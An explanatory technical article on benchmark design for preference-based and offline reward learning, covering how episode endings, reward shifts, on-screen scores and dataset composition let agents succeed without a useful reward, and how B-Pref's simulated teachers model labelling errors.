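When the mean reward is zero, an agent gains by prolonging the episode if it does better than average and by ending it if it does worse. The effect of the shift therefore depends on which steps are averaged. If half the steps come from the steady hopper in the example and half from the clumsy one, the mean is 1.5. After the shift, the steady hopper earns +500 and the clumsy one −10. But if half come from the steady hopper and half from a faster one that earns 4 points per step, the mean is 3, the same amount whose subtraction made falling attractive in the example. The best policy is still to hop fast, which now earns +1,000. But an agent that has only learned to hop steadily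 would do better to fall, and training may well push it toward falling before it learns to hop faster.

Another convention is to shift the reward so that its lowest value is zero. No step then has a negative reward, which gives the agent a reason to survive even if the rest of the learned reward is noise. On Hopper this looks like successful preference learning, but it would look like failure on a task where the agent should finish quickly. Two research groups could collect identical labels, fit them equally well, and still report opposite results because one line of code shifts the reward differently.

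Christiano and colleagues' own results are safe from this, because they made all episodes the same length.

### Imitation algorithms with a built-in sign

The clearest measurements come from adversarial imitation learning, a neighbouring field in which the agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of comparisons. A classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a step came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent earns reward for steps that look like the expert's. The best-known algorithm of this kind is Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL).

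Several formulas can turn $D$ into a reward, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the choice between them can matter more than the demonstrations. The formula $-\log(1 - D)$ is never negative, so it rewards survival regardless of what the discriminator has learned. The formula $\log D$ is never positive, so it penalises the agent for every step. A third, $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, can take either sign. It tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations, and agents often learn to end the episode to avoid further penalties.

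To test how much the sign of the reward contributes on its own, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action, so that the first formula gives a constant reward of about 0.69. On Hopper the agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. A hopper that stood still for the whole episode would score the same, so the agent may have learned little more than how to balance. It also beat behaviour cloning, but cloning was at a disadvantage because the experiments used only every twentieth step of the demonstrations, to make the task harder. Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledge that when cloning is trained on the full recordings, it competes well with GAIL.

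Giving the reward the wrong sign for a task hurts the agent as much as the right sign helps it. In one example from Kostrikov and colleagues, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. A second agent goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. By their figures, a fully trained discriminator gives about 0.30 for the move from state 1 to state 2, 0 for the step back, and 0.477 for the move to the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's return is 0.77 and the second agent's is 1.06, because the second agent receives the reward for the first move twice. Kostrikov and colleagues found the same problem with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block in as few steps as possible. With the always-positive reward and no correction for endings, the agent failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

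Freire and colleagues used their two EarlyTerm tasks to compare three implementations of GAIL. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. An early version of the imitation library's GAIL was one of the two that favoured long episodes. A researcher who compared the three only on Hopper-like tasks would conclude that the third was broken, while one who used only goal-reaching tasks would conclude that the other two were.

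Shin and colleagues credit Freire and colleagues with finding that a reward of +1 or −1 everywhere is often sufficient for imitating policies on standard benchmarks. Freire and colleagues' paper, DERAIL, shows more narrowly that the sign decides the outcome on two tiny tasks designed to test this, and that popular software gets the sign right or wrong by accident. For standard tasks, the better evidence is Kostrikov and colleagues' Hopper run, which reached a third of expert performance, so "sufficient" is too strong for Hopper. It is fair for CartPole, where staying up is the whole task.

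### Removing the alive bonus

On its own, deleting the alive bonus from the true reward does very little to fix the problem, even though the bonus is the part that rewards mere survival.

When early termination is on, the body is upright at every recorded step except possibly the last of an episode. The alive bonus therefore adds the same amount to both segments in nearly every comparison, and a simulated teacher gives the same labels with or without it. In the current version of Hopper, a segment that contains the fall gets one point less. According to Gymnasium's version notes, a bug in earlier versions gave the bonus even on that step, so in those versions the bonus would not change any labels. The same labels produce the same learned reward and, with the same random seed, the same agent.

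Removing the alive bonus changes only the final score. An agent that stands still scores about 0 instead of 1,000, which makes a constant reward look worse. But a constant reward of +1 still trains the agent to balance, because the episode still ends when the agent falls, and balance is a large part of learning to hop. Any forward movement the agent happens to keep up for 1,000 steps also counts fully toward its score.

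This also means that preference learning with equal-length segments cannot recover the alive bonus under early termination. If the agent still earns the bonus, the cause is either the learned reward's zero point or the data.

### Fixing the length of every episode

Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their versions of the robotics tasks. The episode continues after a fall, and a penalty in the hidden true reward replaces the termination rule. The agent has to learn about this penalty from the teacher's answers. The researchers also dropped the control cost because a person watching a video clip cannot see torque.

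When Gymnasium's `terminate_when_unhealthy` setting is false, every Hopper episode runs for the full 1,000 steps. The alive bonus then plays the opposite role from before. Only segments in which the body stands, rather than lies on the floor, earn the bonus, and the teacher's labels reflect the difference. An experimenter who fixes the horizon therefore has good reason to keep the bonus or add a penalty like Christiano and colleagues'. Without either, the true reward is little more than forward speed, and a body that slides along the floor might do quite well.

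In older versions that give the bonus on every step, a fallen hopper receives the same +1 as an upright one if the experimenter fixes the horizon by ignoring the simulator's end signal. The bonus is then a constant, and the true reward penalizes falling only through the loss of speed.

The imitation library's developers strongly recommend testing reward learning only on fixed-length tasks. By default, the library stops with an error if someone tries to train GAIL or Christiano and colleagues' method on a task whose episodes vary in length. Behaviour cloning is exempt because it learns from single steps and cannot exploit an episode's ending. The library's paper, *imitation* (2022), repeats the advice and adds that variable lengths have confounded earlier evaluations.

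Fixed-length episodes make training slower than early termination does, because they continue after the outcome is settled. If a hopper falls at step 20 of a 1,000-step episode, it spends the remaining 980 steps on the floor. A fixed length can also make a task less realistic.

### Absorbing states and automatic resets

Some tasks, such as driving a car to the top of a hill, cannot sensibly continue after they end. For these, a programmer can keep the ending but hide it inside a fixed-length episode.

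One way to keep episode length fixed is to send the agent to an absorbing state, which no action can leave. *Utilities* in seals includes a wrapper for this, a piece of code that sits between the agent and the simulator. After the original episode ends, the wrapper ignores the agent's actions and returns the same observation and reward at every step until the time is up. By default, the reward is 0 and the observation is the last one from the original episode.

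An absorbing state makes the zero point learnable. A segment with 10 steps of hopping and 40 steps in the absorbing state is as long as a segment with 50 steps of hopping, so the teacher's choice between them shows whether the ended state is better or worse than carrying on. This works only if the reward model assigns the absorbing state its own value. If the training code implicitly sets that value to zero, as Kostrikov and colleagues found in the standard imitation algorithms, the old problem returns. Their correction adds a number to each observation, 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, so that the discriminator can learn what the ended state is worth. With this correction, the agent quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrators on the robot-arm tasks.

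The imitation developers object that this does not stop the leak and only lets all algorithms exploit it equally. They are right that a reward model can still do well on the test by exploiting the leak. A truly constant reward fails, because it is the same in the absorbing state as everywhere else. But a reward model that has learned only that the marked state is bad gets nearly all the benefit that the termination rule used to provide, because the simulator still applies the programmer's definition of a fall. If the fallen body instead stays in the simulation, the model has to work out what a fall is from joint angles and heights. On Hopper this is not hard, because the height and tilt of the torso are the first two numbers in the observation.

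The other way is to restart the task without telling the agent. A second seals wrapper hides the end signal and resets the simulator immediately, so the agent experiences one continuous run. Christiano and colleagues did the same for Atari games, restarting the game when it ended but sending the agent no signal of this or of a lost life. A constant reward is useless under this arrangement too. However, the agent may lose little by failing. A hopper that falls restarts upright, so if only forward speed counts, it might do well by diving forwards repeatedly. Christiano and colleagues' simulated teacher therefore penalized the end of a game in every Atari game except Pong.

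### Scores and life counters on the screen

Like episode endings, screen images can reveal a simulator's reward. Many Atari games print the score on the screen, which the agent and the reward model see. A reward model that learns to read the digits can match the teacher's preferences almost perfectly without learning anything about good play. A counter of remaining lives offers a similar shortcut.

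Training on zero or constant rewards can reveal a termination rule that helps the agent, but it does not reveal whether the reward model is reading the score from the display. An agent trained on a constant reward has no reason to use the score, so it fails, and the task appears to depend on its reward as it should. Detecting the fault requires hiding the display, retraining the reward model and comparing the results.

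Gleave, Freire and colleagues (2020), in *seals User Guide*, address both problems together. They adapt widely used benchmarks by removing side channels, including episode boundaries and scores in the observation. They also make sure that the observation contains everything needed to compute the reward, because otherwise even a perfect method could fail. The work is less complete for games than for robots. According to the package's download page, *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, seals includes Atari games with constant-length episodes, but most of them still show the score. The project's commit notes on GitHub mention a wrapper for masking the score, so experimenters should check whether it is active for the game they use.

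### When to keep an early ending

The imitation developers do allow variable-length episodes for studying the bias itself, for checking that code runs, and for tasks where the ending condition is trivial but the goal is complex. Their example of such a task is a robot solving a Rubik's cube in an episode that ends if it falls over. A robot that knows only that it should not fall still has almost all of the task to learn. The developers ask anyone who relies on this exception to disclose the side channel prominently.

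Disclosure is more useful when it includes the scores of agents trained on a constant positive reward and a constant negative reward. For the cube-solving robot, both agents should score close to zero. In Hopper, the agent trained on +1 could reach about 1,000 points, so only the preference-trained agent's points above that can count in favour of its learned reward.

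## Datasets and tasks that make the reward matter

Fixing the length of every episode stops the termination rule from helping the agent. An offline agent can still benefit from its dataset, because pessimism keeps it close to the recorded behavior whatever reward it trains on. A designer therefore needs a dataset in which an agent can stay close to the recorded behavior and still do the task badly.

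### What the recordings must contain

Let $\Pi_D$ be the set of policies that stay within a dataset $D$ for a whole episode, and let $J(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward. A strongly pessimistic agent ends up somewhere in this set, so its score satisfies

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi_D} J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\text{agent}) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_D} J(\pi)$$

The dataset sets an upper and a lower limit on the score, and the reward can move the score only between them. The dataset must contain the data an agent needs to learn good behaviour under the true reward, or even a perfect learned reward will fail. It must also contain the data needed to learn sustained bad behaviour, or even a terrible reward will succeed. For example, if a recording stops one step after a robot stumbles, a pessimistic agent can't learn from it to keep behaving badly for 1,000 steps.

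A good test dataset consists mostly of bad or irrelevant behaviour, with enough good behaviour for an agent trained on an accurate reward to learn from. An agent trained on a trivial reward seldom scores at the lower limit. With an algorithm such as AWR, it roughly copies the data, so it scores about as well as the average recording. If nine recordings in ten are good, it does well even though the dataset contains bad behaviour.

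| Type of data | Material for good behaviour | Material for lasting bad behaviour | How trivial rewards do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Plenty | Almost none | About as well as the true reward |
| Medium-expert | Plenty | Mostly mediocre behaviour | Usually close to the true reward |
| Random | Fragments | Plenty, unless failure ends the recording | Varies with the algorithm and the episode rules |
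| Medium-replay | From late in training | From early in training | Anywhere from equal to far worse |
| Multi-task | For many goals | Behaviour aimed at other goals | Usually far worse |

Shin and colleagues conclude that mainly random data and multi-task data suit reward learning best. The case for random data is weaker. On HalfCheetah-Random, where recordings run to full length, the true reward raises CQL's score by more than 3,000 points. On Hopper-Random, where a fall ends the recording, CQL scores 968.9 with the true reward, 512.0 with a constant and 11.0 with zero. The positive constant recovers about half the score because of length bias. On Flow-Ring-Random, a traffic task on a circular road, AWR scores −42.5 with the true reward and −42.9 with the constant. An untrained policy scores −166.2, so AWR learned something useful from these recordings, but hardly any of the improvement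 came from the true reward.

D4RL's medium-replay data often do little to separate the true reward from a constant one, although they seem ideal for the purpose because they run from an agent's first clumsy attempts to moderate skill. On Hopper-Medium-Replay, AWR scores 1045.6 with the true reward and 1127.4 with the constant. CQL makes better use of the same data, scoring 2484.2 with the true reward and 1970.3 with the constant, but the constant still gets about four fifths of the true reward's score. One likely reason is that an agent in training soon gets past its worst phase, so most of the recorded behaviour is moderate.

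Multi-task data meet the condition more reliably. The recordings for the two Maze2D tasks consist of one long run in which the ball travels to one random location after another. The experimenter then picks a target that had no special role in the recording. The data include trips to the target but also trips everywhere else, so a policy that copies the data wanders. The agent can learn to reach the target and stay there only if the reward identifies it.

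Such a task also reveals differences that a check against fresh labels misses. On Maze2D-Medium, Shin and colleagues measured how often each learned reward predicted the teacher's answer on new pairs. With randomly chosen training pairs, the learned reward was right 68.6% of the time, and the resulting policy scored 71.6 on a scale where training on the true reward scores 100. One of their active methods, which selects pairs on which randomly thinned copies of the reward network disagree, was right 79.5% of the time, but its policy scored only 52.6. These are averages over three training runs, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, a reward can predict the teacher's answers more accurately and produce a worse policy, and only a task that depends on its reward can show this.

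### Stitching

Multi-task recordings rarely contain the whole behaviour the experimenter wants, so the agent has to produce it by joining parts of different recordings, which researchers call stitching.

Suppose four corridors meet at a central square. One recording goes from the left end through the centre and then down. Another goes from the bottom through the centre and then right. The agent starts at the left end and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the right end, three steps beyond the centre. Neither recording covers the whole route from left to right.

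An algorithm that estimates the value of a state from the value of the next one can still find the route. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it learns from the second recording that turning right at the centre is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The first recording starts by going from the left end to the centre, so the algorithm passes this value back along those steps as 0.73, 0.66 and 0.59. Turning down at the centre is worth only 0.66, because the agent would have to come back up through the centre to reach the goal. The agent therefore follows the first recording to the centre and the second from there.

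Algorithms differ in how well they do this. One that values each action by the return of the recording it came from gives the first recording's opening steps a value of zero, because that recording never reached the goal. It would still turn right at the centre, but it would not favour the steps that lead there.

Stitching helps a test because the policy must choose a turn wherever recorded trajectories cross. A reward of zero gives both turns the same value, and a cloned policy takes each turn about as often as it appears in the data. If the desired behaviour requires five correct turns in a row and the data split evenly at each, a cloned policy gets all five right about 3% of the time.

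### Opposite goals on the same recordings

Shin and colleagues built several tasks around this idea. The first modifies Maze2D-Medium by adding a region in the middle of the maze that the teacher does not want the ball to enter. After 25 comparisons, selected for disagreement among several reward models, the agent reached the target by a longer route around the region. The recordings contain both routes, since the ball crossed the maze in every direction. A reward based only on the target's location would not favor the detour.

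For the second set of tasks they used D4RL's open maze, a room without inner walls. In the recordings, a point-shaped robot travels between random starting points and goals on a grid of five by three. From these trips, Shin and colleagues trained agents to:

- circle the room counter-clockwise;
- circle it clockwise;
- trace the figure 2 as a digital clock shows it;
- trace a Z;
- stay near the top.

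No recorded segment contains a complete counter-clockwise orbit. One of the researchers labeled the orbit task by comparing short clips, and the trained agent orbited repeatedly.

The two orbits make an especially strong pair. The robot observes its position $(x, y)$ and its velocity $(v_x, v_y)$, so with the origin at the centre of the room, a simple reward for circling counter-clockwise would be

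$$r_{\text{ccw}} = x\,v_y - y\,v_x$$

This is positive when the robot circles counter-clockwise and negative when it circles clockwise. The matching reward for the clockwise task is $r_{\text{cw}} = -r_{\text{ccw}}$, and so every policy satisfies

$$J_{\text{cw}}(\pi) = -J_{\text{ccw}}(\pi)$$

A policy loses on one task whatever it gains on the other, so its average score over the two is exactly zero. A trivial reward is the same for both tasks, so an agent trained on it also averages zero, regardless of its algorithm or data. An agent can score above zero on both tasks only if it receives information about the direction.

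Shin and colleagues show the maze results only as drawings of the robot's paths. The drawings are convincing for the orbits, which are clearly not random trips, but they provide no scores for comparison with other methods. Anyone who reuses these tasks should define a true reward, such as the one above, and report returns.

Shin and colleagues modified CartPole so that every episode lasts 200 steps, the pole can swing below the track, and the cart can leave the visible area. Using 1,000 recordings of a random controller, they trained one agent to balance the pole and two others to spin it like a windmill in opposite directions. All three also had to keep the cart near the middle.

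| Behaviour | Steps out of 200 in the recordings | Steps out of 200 after preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23.07 | 111.35 |
| Spinning clockwise | 71.39 | 128.20 |
| Spinning counter-clockwise | 72.12 | 190.37 |

Shin and colleagues report no trivial-reward agents on this task, but the two spinning goals partly make up for that. A pole cannot turn both ways in one step, so any single policy's two counts add up to at most 200. The same limit holds on average for agents trained on a trivial reward, because that reward is the same for both tasks. The preference-trained agents reached 128.20 and 190.37, a total of 318.57, so the labels must have made a difference.

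Taken alone, the clockwise result is much weaker than the counter-clockwise one. A step counts if the cart is in view and the pole is moving in the right direction, however slowly. An agent that kept the cart in view and let the pole swing back and forth would score about 100 in each direction, and the clockwise agent scored not much more than that. The recordings contain almost the same amount of both directions, so the 62-step difference between the two agents must come from the reward learning or the policy training, and a run on the true reward would show which.

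The balancing agent had nearly five times as many balanced steps as the recordings, but the pole was down or the cart was out of view for almost half of each episode. If the policy came from AWR, the recordings can reasonably substitute for the missing zero-reward agent, because AWR with a reward of zero copies the data. A more strongly pessimistic algorithm would need its own zero-reward run.

### Robot-arm recordings that Choi and colleagues built for the purpose

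In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built datasets on which wrong rewards should fail, then tested whether they do. Most of the tasks come from Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button or closing a box. The score is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

For their medium-replay data, Choi and colleagues trained online agents on the true reward with three random seeds and kept all the data collected during training. They stopped when the average success rate was near 50%. Because they measured it only every 50,000 steps, the final rate ranged from 32% on sweep, where the arm pushes an object aside, to 78% on lever-pull. The data therefore range from an arm that achieves nothing to one that succeeds about half the time.

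Their medium-expert data are less expert than the name suggests. Each set combines:

- 50 recordings of an expert at the task;
- 50 of the expert with the object and goal in other positions;
- 100 of an expert at a different Meta-World task;
- 200 of a random policy;
- 200 of a policy that takes the expert's action half the time and a random one otherwise.

Choi and colleagues also added random noise to every policy. Only one recording in twelve shows the expert doing the task itself, compared with half of the data in D4RL's medium-expert sets.

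To check the datasets, Choi and colleagues trained agents on the three wrong rewards that Li and colleagues had used: zero, random numbers and the negated true reward. They used Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that trains its policy by weighted copying, as AWR does. The table compares these agents' results on the medium-replay data with those of two preference-learning methods, each given 500 labels. The plain model is the standard Bradley-Terry reward model, and LiRE is the method Choi and colleagues propose.

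| Task | True reward | Zero or random, whichever is higher | Negated reward | Plain model | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| button-press-topdown | 88.33 | 13.00 | 0.00 | 9.60 | 67.20 |
| box-close | 93.40 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 10.33 | 51.53 |
| dial-turn | 75.40 | 16.07 | 2.40 | 50.20 | 79.07 |
| sweep | 98.33 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 79.80 | 77.53 |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 56.27 | 1.67 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 79.13 |
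| sweep-into | 78.80 | 24.73 | 0.07 | 24.80 | 49.13 |
| drawer-open | 100.00 | 25.67 | 0.00 | 98.07 | 99.40 |
| lever-pull | 98.47 | 1.27 | 0.00 | 50.53 | 95.67 |

All eight tasks pass easily. The true reward beats the better trivial reward by at least 54 points on every task and by 98 on sweep. The negated reward brings the success rate to almost zero, which shows that the recordings also contain enough bad behaviour for an agent to keep behaving badly. The three medium-expert tasks pass too, with scores between 65 and 85 for the true reward and no higher than 5 for any wrong reward.

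Choi and colleagues ran the same check on replay data from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies whose episodes continue after a fall. The return on its one-legged hopper is 157.95 with the true reward and at most 19.79 with a wrong one. D4RL's Hopper-Medium-Replay, which also contains replay data from a one-legged body, showed no such gap with AWR. We therefore can't tell from a dataset's name whether it makes a good test. The two tests differ in several ways, including the rule that ends an episode, the skill of the recorded agent and the algorithm, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

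### What 500 labels reveal on these tasks

On button-press-topdown, the plain model scores 9.60 with 500 labels, no better than the 12.07 from a zero reward. Doubling the labels gave 9.27. The true reward scores 88.33, so without the zero-reward result, a reader might mistake the plain model's score for modest progress.

Choi and colleagues compared LiRE with six other methods on Sweep-into, and five of them scored between 20.53 and 25.87. The zero-reward agent scored 24.73. Their main results table includes the true reward but not the wrong rewards, which are in an appendix, so the five scores look like partial success. Adding a zero-reward row to the table would prevent that.

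Drawer-open shows that a task can depend on its reward without ranking methods well. The reward is worth 74 points there, but the plain model scores 98.07, compared with 99.40 for LiRE and 100 for the true reward, so even a rough reward is evidently enough to open the drawer. The task still exposes serious failures. Inverse Preference Learning, which trains a policy from the labels without a separate reward model, scores 19.00, less than an agent with no reward. Drawer-open is a useful first check on new code, but a benchmark meant to separate good methods also needs harder tasks.

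LiRE's gains come from two changes. It inserts each new segment into a ranked list, using binary search to find its place, whereas the usual approach draws a fresh pair of segments for each label. It also trains the reward model on pairs that the teacher never compared but the ranking implies, such as A and C when A ranks below B and B below C. One label yields 11.33 training pairs on average.

The other change replaces the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry formula. With $R_1$ and $R_2$ as the sums of the learned reward over the two segments, which LiRE keeps positive, the formula becomes

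$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}$$

For sums of 2 and 1, this gives 0.67 instead of 0.73. Adding 10 to the reward at each of three steps changes the sums to 32 and 31 and the prediction to 0.51. The constant no longer cancels, so even labels on segments of equal length constrain the zero point of the reward. Choi and colleagues chose this form because it stretches the differences between the best segments, not for its effect on the zero point.

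On button-press-topdown, the ranked lists alone raise the plain model's score from 9.60 to 12.87, the new formula alone raises it to 36.87, and the two together raise it to 67.20. On drawer-open, all four combinations score between 97.20 and 99.40, so an experimenter who tested only that task would conclude that neither change matters.

Part of LiRE's lead over the plain model arose because the plain model was undertrained. Choi and colleagues trained every reward model for 300 passes through the labels. With 5,000 passes, the plain model's score rises from 9.60 to 32.87 on button-press-topdown and from 0.13 to 25.40 on the version with a wall. These tasks revealed the undertraining, but they can do so only if someone tries longer training, because a low score alone does not show which part of a method is at fault.

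### When a learned reward beats the true one

On button-press-topdown-wall, where the arm has to reach over a wall to press the button, LiRE succeeds 79.13% of the time, compared with 56.27% for the agent trained on the true reward. LiRE also does slightly better on dial-turn. The true-reward agent's score is therefore useful for comparison but isn't an upper bound.

This can happen because the agents are trained on rewards but scored on success rate. Meta-World's true reward, which is used to label the segments and train the reference agent, gives between 0 and 10 points per step for progress towards the goal. An agent can collect many points by holding the arm close to the button without pressing it. LiRE's agent could therefore succeed more often while earning less of the true reward. Reporting both the return and the success rate would show whether it does.

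LiRE's formula suggests another explanation. Choi and colleagues point out that it has the same effect as taking the exponential of the reward that the usual formula would learn, which makes the best behaviour stand out more. Perhaps IQL learns better from a reward of that shape. One could test this by training IQL on the exponential of the true reward. If that agent also beats 56.27%, the shape of the reward explains the result, rather than anything in the preferences.

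For the degradation percentage and similar measures, this means that a value above 100% of the true reward's score doesn't indicate an error, and that the distance to the true reward can understate how much better methods could improve on a task. It also makes the lower reference point more important. On this task, we can tell that LiRE's reward contains information because the zero-reward agent reaches only 1.67%.

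### Other researchers reuse the recordings

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used these datasets to test their method, APPO, because agents cannot learn the tasks from random or constant rewards. They took most of the comparison scores from Choi and colleagues but reran the plain model themselves. With 500 labels, their run scored 29.12 on box-close, compared with 10.33 in Choi and colleagues' results, and 79.28 on lever-pull, compared with 50.53. The scores on button-press-topdown were close, at 10.08 and 9.60. Differences of about 20 or 30 points between two runs of the same standard method are as large as many of the improvements that papers report, so new methods need to be compared with a baseline run in the same code.

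Choi and colleagues checked the property that attracted Kang and Oh only with IQL, for which it holds. APPO instead trains a policy against a value function that lowers the value of the policy's own actions relative to the recorded ones, much as ATAC does. On Hopper-Medium, ATAC with a reward of zero scored far above a policy that copied the data. Such an adversarial method might also score higher than IQL when trained on the Meta-World recordings without a reward, and IQL's zero-reward scores cannot rule this out.

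Even so, those scores help interpret APPO's results. On button-press-topdown, APPO scores 53.52 with 500 labels, far above the score from any trivial reward. On sweep-into it scores 24.08, almost exactly what IQL scores with a reward of zero. Kang and Oh summarise their comparison by each method's average rank, and on sweep-into APPO ranks third of five. A method can improve its average rank by beating others on a task where none of them learned much, which is a reason to count wins only on tasks where a method clearly beats the trivial rewards.

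### Exploration data for many goals

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) moved away from D4RL's running tasks because, they say, offline agents can do well on D4RL with wrong rewards. Their main experiments instead use 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with recordings from ExORL, a collection that Yarats and colleagues released in 2022.

The agents that made these recordings had no task. They followed random network distillation, which rewards an agent for reaching states that a predictor network has not yet learned to predict. This produces varied behaviour that favours no particular goal, so one set of recordings can serve many tasks for the same body. Yang and colleagues test a two-legged cheetah on running and walking, both forwards and backwards, and a point-shaped robot on going to each of four corners.

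Like the two orbits, the opposite walking directions test whether the labels steer the agent. A perfect episode is worth 1,000 points, and a step forwards earns nothing on the backward task, so one policy can earn at most about 1,000 points on the two tasks together. Yang and colleagues' method, FB-PbRL, first learns a family of policies from the recordings without any reward, then uses 2,000 labelled pairs to select and refine one. It scores 920.3 walking forwards and 983.3 walking backwards, or 1,903.6 together. That is strong evidence that the labels steer the agent, although the main results include no zero-reward run. Among the five older methods in the comparison, only LiRE gets past 1,000, with 1,009.0.

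The scores for the walker, another two-legged body, are harder to interpret. The five older methods cluster closely on every task:

| Walker task | Range of the five older methods | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 199.1 to 219.6 | 961.5 |
| Stand | 394.5 to 436.5 | 980.3 |
| Run | 88.8 to 96.4 | 503.7 |
| Flip | 247.5 to 267.4 | 606.0 |

These methods use the labels in different ways, and some do not learn a reward at all. If the labels determined the scores, the scores would probably differ more. All five methods may score close to what their algorithms would achieve on these recordings without any labels, and a zero-reward run would show whether they do. FB-PbRL's lead is real in either case, but it would then reflect learning from exploration data more than inferring preferences.

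The four corners show what happens when the data contain too little to learn good behaviour from. FB-PbRL scores 926.6 for the top left corner and 6.2 for the bottom right. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the recordings, which seldom visit the bottom right corner, and to short segments that reveal little about it. Their second comparison supports this explanation, because five methods that receive the true reward for 10,000 recorded steps instead of preferences score only between 0.2 and 236.1 for that corner. A low score there is therefore little evidence that a learned reward is wrong. Exploration data cover many states but cover them unevenly, so an experimenter should run the true reward on every goal before including it.

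### D4RL remains in use

In 2024, Choi and colleagues wrote that most papers on offline preference learning had tested their methods on D4RL. Some recent work still uses some of D4RL's tasks. Yang and colleagues dropped the running tasks but kept one in which a robotic hand turns a pen, because people had already labelled segments for it. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for choosing which pairs to show the teacher, uses Meta-World and D4RL's AntMaze, in which a four-legged body must find its way through a maze.

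AntMaze may well be a better choice than Hopper, since an agent can go wrong in many ways in a maze. But it was not among the 17 datasets that Shin and colleagues checked, and their good results for mazes came from recordings of a ball travelling to random places. Whether an AntMaze dataset works as a test depends on how many of its recordings already lead to the goal, and on whether the algorithm can reach the goal without a reward. OPRIDE reports strong results from as few as ten comparisons on Meta-World. With so few labels, the learned reward starts out close to a trivial one, so a zero-reward agent trained with the same algorithm is needed as a baseline to measure what the ten comparisons added.

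## Simulated teachers that make mistakes

In the experiments described so far, the simulated teacher adds up the true reward over each segment and always prefers the segment with the larger sum. Human teachers misclick, forget how a segment began, and sometimes see no difference between two segments. B-Pref imitates these faults with a short program that researchers still use in 2026. The faulty teachers test whether reward learning still works when some labels are wrong, but not whether the task needs a reward at all.

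### Four tasks and a ratio

B-Pref has two walking tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, Walker-walk (two legs) and Quadruped-walk (four legs). It also has two robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, Button Press and Sweep Into, in which the arm presses a button or pushes an object into a hole. Agents train online and observe joint positions and similar readings, not camera images. The true reward gives feedback throughout the task. Lee and colleagues chose these observations and this reward to keep the difficulties of vision and exploration out of the results.

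The teacher compares segments of 50 steps in the walking tasks and 25 steps in the arm tasks. The limit on how many questions an agent may ask ranges from 500 to 2,000 on the walking tasks and is 10,000 or 20,000 on the arm tasks. An agent's score is its result divided by the result of an agent trained on the true reward, using return for the walking tasks and success rate for the arm tasks.

### How the teacher answers

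The program knows the true reward $r$ at every step of both segments and works through four steps:

1. If neither segment's total reaches a skip threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, the teacher declines to answer and the learner discards the pair. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth preferring in either clip.
2. If the totals differ by less than a threshold $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, the teacher calls the segments equal. The learner then trains towards a predicted probability of one half.
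3. Otherwise, the teacher draws its choice at random, using the Bradley-Terry formula with two extra settings, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.
4. With probability $\epsilon$, the teacher reports the opposite of its choice.

The probability in the third step is

$$P(\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^i_t\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^i_t\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^j_t\big)}$$

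where $H$ is the number of steps in a segment. The constant $\beta$ controls how reliably the teacher picks the better segment. At $\beta = 0$ it flips a coin, and as $\beta$ grows towards infinity it always picks the larger sum. The factor $\gamma$ makes the teacher short-sighted about the past. The last step has a weight of 1 and earlier steps count for less, which is the reverse of ordinary discounting.

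Take a segment A with rewards (5, 1, 0) and a segment B with rewards (0, 1, 4.5). Their totals are 6 and 5.5, so a perfect teacher prefers A. A myopic teacher with $\gamma = 0.9$ values A at 0.81 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.95 and B at 0.9 × 1 + 4.5 = 5.4, so it prefers B. The six standard teachers answer as follows:

| Teacher | Setting that differs from the perfect teacher | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None ($\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$, both thresholds 0) | A |
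| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | A with probability 0.62 |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | A with probability 0.90 |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$, here 7 | No answer, because both totals are below 7 |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$, here 1 | Tie, because the totals differ by 0.5 |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | B |

Lee and colleagues change one setting at a time to isolate each fault, but the program can combine faults. A myopic teacher that also flips a tenth of its answers would pick B 90% of the time. Their supplement lists $\epsilon = 0$ for the Mistake teacher, which would make it identical to Oracle. The main text gives 0.1, so the zero is almost certainly a misprint.

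### The same setting means different things on different tasks

A fixed threshold would not suit tasks whose rewards have different scales, so Lee and colleagues tie both thresholds to the agent's current performance:

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}}$$

$T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the current policy's average return, so the threshold is a tenth of the average segment's total reward. If a walker averages 600 points per 1,000-step episode, the average 50-step segment totals 30 points and the threshold is 3. The Equal teacher then treats totals of 30 and 28 as a tie, and the Skip teacher rejects a pair only if both totals are below 3. In the example above, an equality threshold of 1 corresponds to an agent that averages 10 points per three-step segment, while a skip threshold of 7 would require an average of 70.

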